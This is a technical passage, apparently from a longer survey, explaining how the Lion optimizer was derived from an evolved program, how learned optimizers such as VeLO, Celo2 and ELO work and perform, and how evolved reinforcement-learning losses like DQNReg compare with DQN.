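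With less training data in the proxy, the search was more likely to find rules that limit overfitting. Shorter searches tended to find small variations on AdamW, including two that closely resemble human designs. One adds up squared gradients without giving older ones less weight, as AdaGrad does. The other measures how far each gradient is from its running average, as AdaBelief does. Both are rediscoveries of a kind, but the search started from AdamW, which is only a few edits away from either rule.

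### From the evolved program to Lion

The program behind Lion had 21 lines, eight of which never affected its output. Removing those eight and slightly rearranging the rest leaves 12 lines. The table shows the two blending operations in lines 3 and 5 as weighted sums.

| Line | Calculation | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g = g, scaled down if the whole gradient is longer than lr | deleted it |
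| 2 | g = arcsine of g | deleted it |
| 3 | m = 0.101 g + 0.899 v | rounded the constants to 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 4 | m2 = m × m | replaced lines 4, 6 and 7 with one sign function |
| 5 | v = −0.109 g + 1.109 m | rewrote it as an ordinary running average |
| 6 | a = √m2 | see line 4 |
| 7 | update = m / a | see line 4 |
| 8 | wd = 0.4602 w | made the constant an adjustable setting |
| 9 | update = update + wd | kept it |
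| 10 | lr = 0.0002 lr | made the constant an adjustable setting |
| 11 | m = hyperbolic cosine of the update | deleted it |
| 12 | update = update × lr | kept it |

Line 11 has no effect, because line 3 overwrites m at the next step before anything reads it. Lines 1 and 2 do affect the result, but the researchers deleted them because training went just as well without them. Line 2 changes little because the arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself (for 0.1 it is 0.1002).

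Lines 4, 6 and 7 divide m by the square root of its own square. That root is the size of m without its sign, so the division leaves only the sign. For example, −0.3 becomes −0.3 / 0.3 = −1. The search could have used the sign function instead, which was on its list of available functions and is called in one of the eight useless lines of the raw program. The longer version looks like a remnant of AdamW, which divides m by the square root of an average of g² over many steps. The evolved program uses the current m² in place of that average, so the size of m cancels out.

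Line 5 looks strange because it gives the gradient a negative weight. But m already contains some of the gradient from line 3, and putting that in gives:

v = −0.109 g + 1.109 × (0.101 g + 0.899 v) = 0.003 g + 0.997 v

This is a slow running average, so v does the job of momentum and m is only a temporary value. The published version of Lion renames v as m and needs to store nothing else:

c = 0.9 m + 0.1 g
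w ← w − learning rate × (sign(c) + λ w)
m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 g

The term λ w is weight decay, as in AdamW, and λ sets its strength. Lion does not need Adam's correction for averages that start at zero, because rescaling c cannot change its sign.

The researchers describe the default constants of 0.9 and 0.99 as results of the search, but the second comes from rounding. The search produced the factors 0.899 and 1.109, whose product is 0.997. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, they give 0.99. An average that keeps 0.99 of its old value at each step reaches back about 100 steps, while one that keeps 0.997 reaches back more than 300. The team also changed the constants to 0.95 and 0.98 for language models, so people settled part of the rule's behaviour even though the search supplied its structure.

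### One step of Lion

Take two weights, A and B, that both have a momentum of 0.2. The new gradient is 1 for A and −3 for B. The learning rate is 0.0001, and weight decay is off.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Old momentum m | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient g | 1 | −3 |
| c = 0.9 m + 0.1 g | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| sign(c) | 1 | −1 |
| Change in the weight | −0.0001 | +0.0001 |
| New momentum 0.99 m + 0.01 g | 0.208 | 0.168 |

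The two weights move equally far in opposite directions, although B's gradient is three times as large as A's. A gradient of 1,000 would not have moved A any further. B changes direction because its gradient is below −1.8, low enough to outweigh the old momentum in c.

B's stored momentum is still positive, however. If its next gradient is zero, c will be about 0.15 and B will move back to where it was. Lion uses one blend of momentum and gradient to choose the step and a slower-changing one to update the stored momentum, so a single odd gradient can redirect one step without erasing the longer history.

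### How Lion differs from earlier sign methods

People designed sign-based rules long before this search, including Rprop in 1993. A simpler rule, signSGD, moves each weight by the learning rate against the sign of its current gradient. Its designers wanted to reduce the data that computers exchange when they train a network together, but found that it did worse than ordinary methods on image classification. Signum is the same rule but uses the sign of the momentum instead of the gradient.

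*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) points out that Adam is also closely related. Without its running averages, Adam divides g by √g², which gives the sign of g.

Signum uses one running average where Lion uses two blends. With a constant of 0.99, Signum's momentum for weight B would be 0.168, and the surprising gradient would not change the direction of B's update. With a constant of 0.9, the momentum would be −0.12. B's update would then reverse, but so would the running average carried into the next step, and B would keep moving the wrong way if the next gradient were zero.

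The Google team tested whether this matters by training two sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are the percentages of ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly.

| Update rule | Smaller network (22 million weights) | Larger network (87 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| AddSign | 77.37 | 78.50 |
| PowerSign | 77.36 | 78.95 |
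| Sign of momentum, constant 0.9 | 78.23 | 79.54 |
| Sign of momentum, constant 0.99 | 78.19 | 79.90 |
| AdamW | 78.89 | 80.12 |
| Lion | 79.46 | 80.77 |

The sign rule does better than AdamW with two blends but worse with a single running average. Lion's new part is therefore the separation of the two blends, which Neural Optimizer Search could not express.

### The original results

Lion's largest gains were in image tasks. Without the random distortions that engineers often apply to training images, the larger vision transformer reached 77.44% accuracy with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. With strong distortions, the gap shrank to the 0.65 points in the table, and on ResNet-50, an older type of network, it was 0.11 points. On a collection of 300 million images, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy with as little as a fifth of the compute. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final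 quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

Lion also saves memory, because it stores one extra number per weight while AdamW stores two. In one setup, AdamW needed at least 16 chips and Lion needed eight. Each step also ran 2% to 15% faster with Lion. Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads.

The results for language were less consistent. On two smaller text collections, Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. But on a 1.6-trillion-token dataset, models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The Lion models scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, but the researchers consider prediction the more reliable measure. They suggest the choice of optimizer matters less when the data is plentiful and high-quality.

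They also warn that Lion probably has no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. The sign function gives a tiny, noisy gradient as much influence as a large, clear one, and larger batches reduce the noise. In a test on the larger vision transformer, AdamW did best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. Both proxy tasks used batches of 64, so the search found Lion under conditions that suit it badly, and the proxy score could not have rewarded its strength with large batches.

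### Independent tests

The most careful comparisons since then concern language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives. They tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time and repeated the process until nothing improved. They tuned eight settings for AdamW, whereas the Google team had mainly tuned two. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer can easily appear to double the speed of training if its rival has the wrong learning rate.

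Against this stronger AdamW, Lion was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better on models of 130 to 520 million parameters. It did worse relative to AdamW as models grew, the opposite of what the Google team had found. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared setting would have skewed the comparison, as with Muon's learning rate. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss, which leaves out any benefit from Lion's faster steps or lower memory use.

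Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models and confirmed that batch size matters. On a model with 124 million parameters, Lion and Signum did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With batches of 262,000 tokens, Lion overtook AdamW and Signum roughly equalled it. Lion also beat AdamW when its learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training. But at 720 million parameters, both fell behind again even with batches of a million tokens, so small batches cannot explain this. Lion and Signum also needed a lower learning rate as models grew, while AdamW's could stay the same between the two smallest sizes.

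*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) is more favourable to Lion. In its test on a small language model, Lion was 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon was 1.32 times as fast. In heavy-tailed noise, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, and the researchers found this pattern in the gradients of language models. A sign-based rule limits the effect of these extreme values because no gradient, however large, can move a weight by more than the learning rate in one step.

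On language models, Lion performs about as well as AdamW at small sizes and probably worse at larger ones. Its dependable advantage is lower memory use. The twofold speedup has not held up. These benchmarks are weak evidence about image tasks, where the original gains were largest.

In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest rules all multiplied gradients by matrices, as Muon does. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The search that produced Lion could not have found such a rule, because its function list has no matrix multiplication. The Google team acknowledged that the list favoured rules similar to existing ones and lacked the functions for more advanced methods.

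### What Lion optimizes

The search produced Lion without an explanation of why it works. Theorists later supplied part of one with Lion-K, a framework that covers a family of similar rules. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) summarize its main result in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. With weight decay of strength λ, these rules minimize the loss subject to a limit on the weights. For Lion, the limit is that every weight must lie between −1/λ and 1/λ.

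The reason is visible in the update. Suppose the sign term pushes a weight upwards at every step:

w ← w + learning rate × (1 − λ w)

The weight rises while λw is less than 1 and stops at w = 1/λ, where decay cancels the push. A weight that starts above this limit moves towards it, because each step multiplies the excess by 1 − learning rate × λ. In one of the Google team's image experiments, λ was 10, which keeps every weight between −0.1 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient step sets no such limit, because a large enough gradient can outweigh the decay.

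This makes the choice of λ easier to understand, but it does not show that Lion should beat AdamW. Chen and colleagues note that AdamW also solves a constrained problem if it converges. Their own result is that Muon, which was designed by hand, belongs to the Lion-K family, so the theory developed to explain Lion's machine-found formula also covers Muon. Muon limits how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, instead of limiting each weight separately.

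The Google team had suggested another explanation, that the sign function adds noise which prevents overfitting. They reported that the larger vision transformer fitted its training data less closely with Lion than with AdamW, with a loss of 0.75 against 0.61, but was more accurate on new images. Random changes to the trained weights also raised the loss less with Lion, to 1.37 against 3.74 with AdamW. These measurements are consistent with the explanation, but they come from one network and do not show that the noise is the cause.

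### Do searches converge on signs?

A more recent search also arrived at a rule with a sign in it. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved 50 candidates for 50 generations on three collections of small images, which took about 13 hours on one graphics processor. Each candidate was a weighted sum of up to four terms from a list of seven, along with settings such as the learning rate. The winner was:

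w ← w − learning rate × (0.73 sign(g) + 3.63 m / √v)

The second term is Adam's update, with v as the running average of g². After 1,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, the rule scored 0.697 and Adam scored 0.647, where the score is mostly test accuracy. Marfinetz calls the result "convergent evidence" that sign-based updates are effective, because the search found them independently of Lion.

Several details weaken this evidence. The sign of the gradient was one of the seven terms on the list, and another, the gradient divided by its own size, is almost the same. Adam was in the starting population, so the search only needed to add a sign term to it. The winning rule also raises its learning rate gradually at the start and lowers it later, so the sign term may not be the only reason it did well. By the last generation, sign terms appeared 102 times among the 50 candidates, but candidates in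 one population share ancestors, so these were not 102 separate discoveries. There was only one run, and it included no comparison with Lion.

The sign function has appeared in the results of three searches, but in all three, people had included it among the available operations. The resulting rules also use it differently. PowerSign compares two signs and keeps the size of the gradient, Lion discards the size, and the 2025 rule adds a sign to an update that still depends on size. The best evidence that searches converge on the sign function is that the Lion search built it from multiplication, a square root and division instead of using the built-in version. However, AdamW had already supplied the division by a square root, so the search needed few further steps.

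The shared starting material explains most of the agreement. Signs may still be useful, for example because they limit the effect of extreme gradients, but the evidence for that comes from later analysis, not from the agreement between searches. A stronger test, which none of the three projects ran, would remove the sign function and every Adam-like starting program, repeat the search many times, and count how often a sign appears.

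## Training a neural network to be the optimizer: VeLO and its successors

Lion is a short formula that people can read and edit. An update rule can also be a neural network that takes the gradient of a weight as input and outputs the change to that weight. The outer loop then adjusts the numbers inside this network instead of assembling a program from parts. This lets it make many small improvements at once, but the resulting rule is much harder to understand.

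### From a formula to a network

Gradient descent is a very small optimizer network with one input, the gradient, and one adjustable number, the learning rate. With more inputs, such as running averages of the gradient, and some hidden layers, a network can approximate Adam or express rules that nobody has written down. Designers usually apply the same small network to each weight separately, so an optimizer trained on small models can also run on large ones.

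Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived this idea in 2016. Their optimizer was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep information over many steps. They trained the LSTM's weights by backpropagating the model's loss through a limited number of the model's training steps at a time. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), the LSTM reached a lower loss than gradient descent or Adam on small problems.

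Making a neural-network optimizer bigger adds a lot of computation, because the optimizer runs once for every weight at every training step. A bigger optimizer may train a model in fewer steps, but each step takes longer, and an engineer could use the same time to run Adam for more steps.

### How VeLO computes an update

VeLO avoids much of this computation by dividing the work between two networks. A model stores its weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers such as the weight matrix of one layer. A model with hundreds of millions of weights may have only a few hundred tensors, so a calculation that runs once per tensor adds little computation. VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 hidden units for each tensor. The LSTM's output sets the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each, which calculates the update for every weight in that tensor.

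The two networks have different inputs:

- The LSTM receives the fraction of training completed, statistics of the tensor's gradients, and signals that show whether the loss has been falling or rising over several time spans. It also receives a summary from the LSTMs of the other tensors.
- The tiny network receives running averages of the weight's gradient over three time spans, an average of the squared gradient, as in Adam, and a more compact version of that average from Adafactor.

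The tiny network outputs a direction and a size for each update. VeLO combines these with a step size from the LSTM and scales the result by the overall size of the tensor's weights. Metz and colleagues supplied the gradients, the averages that human-designed optimizers use, and the arrangement of the networks. Meta-training then tuned the networks to turn the gradients and averages into good updates.

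VeLO takes about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent. But the optimizer normally takes up a small part of each training step, so the extra time in practice ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the total. VeLO also needs about twice as much memory as Adam.

### Estimating a slope from pairs of training runs

VeLO's outer score is the model's training loss at the end of a run. Most earlier projects used the average loss over the whole run, but Metz and colleagues found that scoring only the end gave lower final losses. The score does not include the loss earlier in the run, and with VeLO that loss can level off or even rise for a while.

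To improve the optimizer, the outer loop needs an estimate of how changing the optimizer's weights would change the final loss. Backpropagation can calculate this in principle, but over thousands of steps the result is often useless. In the one-weight model, for example, each step multiplies the distance from the right weight by 1 − 8 × learning rate. After 1,000 steps, the distance is practically zero with a learning rate of 0.24, but has grown by a factor of more than 10³³ with 0.26. The final loss is almost flat below 0.25 and extremely steep above it, so its slope is either too small to be useful or so large that following it would produce an enormous jump.

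Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, a method that dates from the 1970s. The outer loop adds a small random change ε to the optimizer's weights θ. It then trains one model with θ + ε and another with θ − ε, and compares their final losses, L. Huang and colleagues give the formula for a version that splits each run into segments. For P pairs of complete runs, it reduces to:

estimated gradient = 1 / (2σ²P) × sum over all pairs of ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)]

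Here σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, which is their typical size.

For example, suppose θ is the learning rate of the one-weight model, currently 0.1, and each run lasts one step. With ε = 0.01, the final loss is 0.2304 at a learning rate of 0.11 and 1.2544 at 0.09. If σ is also 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 × (−1.024) / 0.0002 = −51.2. The estimate is negative, so a higher learning rate would lower the loss, and the outer loop raises the learning rate towards the ideal value of 0.125. The estimate happens to equal the exact slope, although it uses only two final losses.

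The method in effect measures the slope of the average loss in a small region around θ, which smooths out cliffs like the one at 0.25. It also saves memory because it doesn't have to store every step of the run.

Its main weakness is noise. Each random change alters all of the optimizer's weights at once, so a single pair of runs gives very little information about any one of them. To reduce the noise, both runs in a pair start from the same model weights and use the same data, and the outer loop averages the estimates from tens of thousands of tasks. Because some tasks have much larger losses than others, the outer loop scales each task's estimate to the same length before averaging.

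Evolution strategies use random changes only to estimate a slope, whereas the regularized evolution behind AutoML-Zero and Lion keeps a population of competing programs. Adam, the human-designed optimizer that VeLO might replace, then uses that estimate to update VeLO's weights.

### Meta-training on random tasks

There was no ready-made collection of training tasks for an optimizer, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates them at random. For each task, it picks a type of network, a size, a dataset and details such as the starting weights. The networks include image classifiers, small language models, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and other learned optimizers. The program also alters some tasks, for example by rescaling the weights or delaying the gradients. Most tasks were tiny, to save compute.

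Meta-training took about four weeks on up to roughly 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, for a total of about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one chip. This is around 40 times the chip time used for Lion, although the chips were of different types.

The researchers were able to do only one full-scale run, and they intervened several times during it. After 17 days, they noticed meta-overfitting and switched to larger tasks. When VeLO began to diverge on some test tasks, they returned to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks per update. Later they raised the maximum length of a training run from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO was doing badly on long runs. They describe the process as relatively ad hoc and not easy to replicate. As with Lion, human judgment was part of the outer loop, and one run cannot show how often the process would succeed.

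### Results on 83 small tasks

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train each model for 10,000 steps, then measured how many steps Adam, with its best learning rate, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%.

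They also compared VeLO with NAdamW, a relative of AdamW with many adjustable settings. They tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each task and kept the best. Without any tuning, VeLO still did better on over 85% of the tasks.

The comparison with Adam favors VeLO, because Adam's learning rate stayed constant, while engineers normally lower it towards the end of training. An appendix compares VeLO with a stronger baseline, which includes versions of Adam with a falling learning rate, on a wider set of 109 tasks. VeLO's median speedup over this baseline was about 2.2, but on its worst 5% of tasks it needed at least about 50 times as many steps as the baseline to reach the same loss. The tuned NAdamW had a lower median speedup, 1.75, but beat the baseline on at least 95% of tasks.

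The researchers also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. This time they compared it with Adam using a learning rate that rose at the start and fell later, and they tried 20 combinations of settings for Adam. VeLO matched or beat the best of these on training loss in five of the six tasks. On the sixth, training a network to predict the properties of molecules, it did about as well as the median Adam run.

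### A schedule that nobody programmed

Engineers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it later (decay). Metz and colleagues programmed neither into VeLO, but found both when they measured the size of its updates. The updates grew quickly at first, shrank, grew slowly until near the end of the run, and then shrank again. The researchers had not seen the slow growth in the middle before. Update sizes also differed by a factor of up to a million between tensors in the same model.

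VeLO adjusts its training to the planned number of steps, which the user has to enter at the start. When the researchers trained the same models for between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss fell sharply just before the planned end of each run. This behaviour could develop because the outer score did not reward a low loss halfway through a run. Anyone who judged VeLO by its progress in the middle of a run could badly underestimate it.

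But the researchers had given VeLO the fraction of training completed so that it could learn a schedule. Meta-training found only the schedule's shape.

VeLO's updates also depend on the loss. In one experiment, the researchers gave it the loss on held-out examples instead of the training loss. When the model began to overfit and this loss rose, VeLO took smaller steps, and the overfitting slowed. Meta-training had never used held-out examples, but a rising training loss is a sign of divergence, and smaller steps are a common remedy. VeLO had probably learned this response to divergence and applied it to overfitting.

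### Where VeLO fails

Metz and colleagues also report tasks on which VeLO did worse than tuned optimizers. These tasks were very unlike those in its meta-training.

VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, while only a few of its meta-training tasks had even 5% as many. On a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse than untuned Adafactor despite using four times as much data per step. Even on a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged until the researchers added a small amount of weight decay, which gave VeLO a setting to tune.

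VeLO also became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 steps, which was the length of the longest runs in its meta-training. On a task of predicting the properties of crystals, it did far better than tuned Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both Adam and its own shorter runs.

VeLO also struggles to continue training an existing model, because its meta-training always started from random weights. When VeLO took over a model that Adam had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. The researchers then tried four ways of extending VeLO's own runs on 620 tasks. The best was to keep VeLO's memory and increase the planned number of steps. Simply running past the planned end was the worst method in 52% of the tests.

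VeLO's meta-training didn't include reinforcement learning either. Its developers tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for moving to the right. With one standard training method, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam. With another, it learned only to stand still. Other researchers have developed separate learned rules for reinforcement learning.

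VeLO's developers also tried using it in place of Adam to meta-train a new optimizer with the same design. The new optimizer improved at first, but training diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO successfully trained an older, simpler learned optimizer. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable.

### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five human-designed optimizers, including Adam and NAdamW, all with default settings. It used four MLCommons tasks: classifying photographs, predicting the properties of molecules, predicting clicks on ads and reconstructing medical scans. The table shows how many of the four tasks each optimizer completed by reaching a target score within a limit on either time or steps.

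| Optimizer | Training target, time limit | Training target, step limit | Validation target, time limit | Validation target, step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VeLO, planned for the full limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the limit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Adam was clearly better at lowering the training loss, which is what the outer loop had selected VeLO to do. On the two tasks where VeLO reached the training target within the step limit, it needed about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam. But VeLO reached more of the validation targets, which measure performance on new examples. Rezk and colleagues suggest this happened because several tasks are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new data.

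They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depended heavily on the planned number of steps they entered. VeLO reached the training target in time on the ads task only when they entered 75% of the full number of steps, and on the molecule task only when they entered the full number.

The two evaluations differ partly because Rezk and colleagues gave Adam a warm-up and a decaying learning rate, while the VeLOdrome comparison used Adam with neither. VeLO's own schedule was therefore much less of an advantage in their tests. Their Adam's learning rate finished decaying after 75% of each task's standard number of steps, and they based the targets on scores after 75% of the limit. This probably suited Adam better than a VeLO run planned for the full limit, since VeLO makes much of its progress just before the planned end. VeLO's slower steps also put it at a disadvantage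 under time limits. On the ads task, each step took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 for NAdamW.

These differences do not explain everything, because Metz and colleagues also used a schedule for Adam on their MLCommons tasks. The two teams had only two MLCommons tasks in common, and their results conflict on both. For the photographs, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the training loss of the best of 20 Adam runs, whereas Rezk and colleagues measured a loss of 0.105 for VeLO and 0.047 for Adam. For the molecules, VeLO was only average in Metz and colleagues' test but had the lowest training loss in Rezk and colleagues' test.

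The two teams' results on the photographs most likely differ because they chose Adam's settings differently. Metz and colleagues took theirs from a range that the benchmark's organizers had chosen for good performance, and Rezk and colleagues say that such ranges are meant to produce good validation results. Settings that prevent overfitting usually raise the training loss. In the independent test, a baseline with tuned settings ended with a training loss of about 0.55 on the photographs, far higher than VeLO's, but it classified 77.4% of new images correctly, against 72.9% for VeLO. An optimizer can therefore look excellent or poor depending on whether the optimizer it is compared with was tuned to fit the training data or to do well on new data.

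The independent test had only four tasks, usually with three runs each, so it is weak evidence about VeLO's average performance. But it shows that VeLO cannot replace Adam without checks, and the case for using 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO depended on many people being able to use it that way.

### Celo2 and the return of hand-built parts

By 2026, researchers were meta-training optimizers with a tiny fraction of that compute by leaving less for the outer loop to find. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) needed only 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. In each of its four meta-training tasks, a small network classified 8-by-8-pixel images. The outer loop used a version of evolution strategies that updates the optimizer every 50 steps rather than at the end of each run, and it scored the optimizer by its average loss.

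Celo2 keeps VeLO's idea of a tiny network that computes an update for each weight, but drops the LSTM. People provide the rest:

- The user chooses the learning rate and sets a schedule with warm-up and decay, both of which VeLO had to learn.
- For weight matrices, Celo2 applies the main operation from Muon, which adjusts the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.
- It then divides each update by its typical size, so the tiny network controls the direction of the update but not its overall scale.
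- AdamW handles biases and other weights that are not in matrices.

With these parts, Celo2 stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2 did better than AdamW and VeLO on this model. On Atari games, a reinforcement learning task, it roughly matched AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

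The researchers tested the scaling step on a language model with 30 million weights, using a version of Celo2 without the Muon operation. The loss was 3.81 with scaling and 3.96 without it. Adding scaling only after meta-training gave a loss of 3.99, so the tiny network has to be meta-trained with it. Randomly rescaling the weights of the meta-training tasks, as VeLO's task generator also did, had an even larger effect. Without it, the loss was 4.42.

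It is less clear how much the learned part contributes to the full version. Moudgil and colleagues describe Celo2 as competitive with Muon, but Muon applies the same operation to ordinary momentum, without a learned network. Celo2's stability on large models is therefore partly evidence that the hand-built parts work.

### Practising the later stages of training

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published ELO, a method meant to improve performance on long runs. In ordinary meta-training, each run starts from random weights, so the optimizer is trained mostly on early steps and very little on later ones, where its errors have built up. ELO saves each run's lowest-loss state, and the next run has an 80% chance of continuing from a saved state instead of starting over.

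This made meta-training unstable, because it exposed the optimizer to difficult late stages before it could handle the early ones. The researchers therefore had it start by imitating a human-designed optimizer, the "expert". At first, the outer score measures only how closely the learned updates match the expert's in direction and size. It then shifts gradually to the model's loss, so that the learned optimizer can outperform the expert. Muon worked best as the expert for Celo2, and AdamW worked best for a simpler design that treats every weight separately.

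Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took less than seven hours on one graphics processor. On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, the resulting optimizer reached a lower loss than AdamW, Muon or the original Celo2. At 1.3 billion weights, it still beat the original Celo2, but Muon reached the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong human-designed ones. They suspect that meta-training on larger tasks would help, but they did not have the compute to try it.

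ELO builds human knowledge into both the outer score and the optimizer. When a learned optimizer starts by imitating Muon and contains Muon's main operation, its resemblance to Muon is not evidence that selection would find such a rule by itself.

### Choosing among past gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) restricted the learned part in a different way. Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients from separate periods: the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. For each group of up to 256 model weights, a network with 37,389 weights sets the proportion of each average in the update, with no negative proportions and a total of one. The network also sets an overall step size, within a fixed limit. Every update is therefore a blend of past gradients, as with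 momentum, but the blend can change at each step.

Meta-training took 0.87 hours on one graphics processor and used four small image and synthetic-data tasks. The researchers returned to backpropagation, as in 2016, and ran it through 20 steps at a time. The slope is less likely to explode over so few steps. The outer score was the loss on held-back examples, whereas VeLO's outer loop used the training loss.

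Choi and colleagues then compared several learned optimizers on 12 small tasks. Nine of the tasks involved graph networks, which process linked data such as citations between papers. The figures are average gains over Adam with its standard settings and a constant learning rate.

| Optimizer | Average gain over Adam |
|---|---|
| Gradient-history optimizer | +5.32% |
| VeLO | +4.46% |
| Celo2 | −6.01% |

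Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam on all nine graph tasks, even though its meta-training had included no graph networks. An unfamiliar type of model therefore does not always cause it to fail. Celo2 probably did poorly because it needs tuning. Moudgil and colleagues had tried seven learning rates on each task, while Choi and colleagues used preset ones.

The new optimizer's result also comes partly from Adam, which updated the input and output layers of the language models. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model, the loss was 3.46 with Adam updating those layers and 3.76 without it, which is hardly better than Adam's own 3.78. Still, the learned blend is useful. On an image task, all three runs with it finished, but all three diverged when the researchers fixed the step size and gave all the stored averages equal weight.

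Their test on BERT-Base, a larger language model with 110 million weights, is hard to interpret. The new optimizer and Adam both ended with a loss of 7.41, about twice what either achieved on BERT-Tiny. A larger model should normally reach a lower loss, so a loss this high suggests that neither optimizer trained it properly.

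## Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In the experiments with Lion and VeLO, people had already decided what the model should predict and how to measure its errors. In reinforcement learning, there are no correct answers to copy. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

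### Learning from a guess about the future

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Many algorithms therefore train the agent to predict its return from each state, and this prediction is called a value function, V. Temporal-difference learning corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + learning rate × (r + γ V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number such as 0.9 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose V(s) is 5, the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises to 5.5. Because V(s′) is also an estimate, the agent updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. Over many steps, information about a distant reward spreads back to the states that lead to it.

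DQN, a human-designed algorithm for playing Atari video games, applies the same idea to Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. A neural network calculates Q, and gradient descent reduces this loss:

loss = (Q(s, a) − Y)², where Y = r + γ × the highest Q in s′

An older copy of the network calculates Y, so that the target stays still while the network learns.

A search for a reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore fix less in advance than a search for an optimizer. It may have to find what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions, as well as how to correct them.

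### Evolving the loss function

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) replaced DQN's loss and kept the rest of the agent. People supplied the Q network, the Adam optimizer, the store of past experience and the exploration method, which was to sometimes take random actions. Each candidate loss was a graph of up to 20 operations, with the results of some feeding into others. The 26 available operations included arithmetic, picking the largest item in a list and running a neural network. The inputs to each graph were the state, action, reward, next state and discount factor.

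The search used regularized evolution, as AutoML-Zero did, and tested about 20,000 programs in three days on 300 processors. To save time, it dropped any program that did badly at CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It scored each remaining program by the average return over all of training, which rewarded fast learning as well as a good final policy.

Starting from random programs, the search found the exact DQN loss when it trained on CartPole and a simulated moon landing. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor. Both losses earned the maximum score on their own training tasks, so the missing discount factor could not have been detected from the score. The DQN loss needs seven operations, well below the limit of 20.

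When the researchers put DQN in the starting population, the final score on five tasks was 40% higher than from random programs. These searches also produced new losses. The simpler one, DQNReg, adds a single term:

loss = (Q(s, a) − Y)² + 0.1 × Q(s, a)

The new term pushes every estimate down. Apart from terms that don't affect learning, the loss equals (Q(s, a) − (Y − 0.05))², so DQNReg is the same as DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. DQN tends to overestimate returns because it builds its targets from the highest of several uncertain estimates. DQNReg's estimates stayed below the true values, but an agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. The other new loss, DQNClipped, pushes estimates down only when they are large compared with the target and otherwise works like DQN.

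On its four training tasks, DQNReg scored 3.907 out of a possible 4, compared with 2.28 for the DQN loss. It also beat the published scores of DQN and two other human-designed algorithms on four Atari games, although the search had used no images. On Road Runner, it scored 65,516, and the best of the others scored 44,127. Four games are a small sample, though, and the researchers did not rerun the other algorithms themselves.

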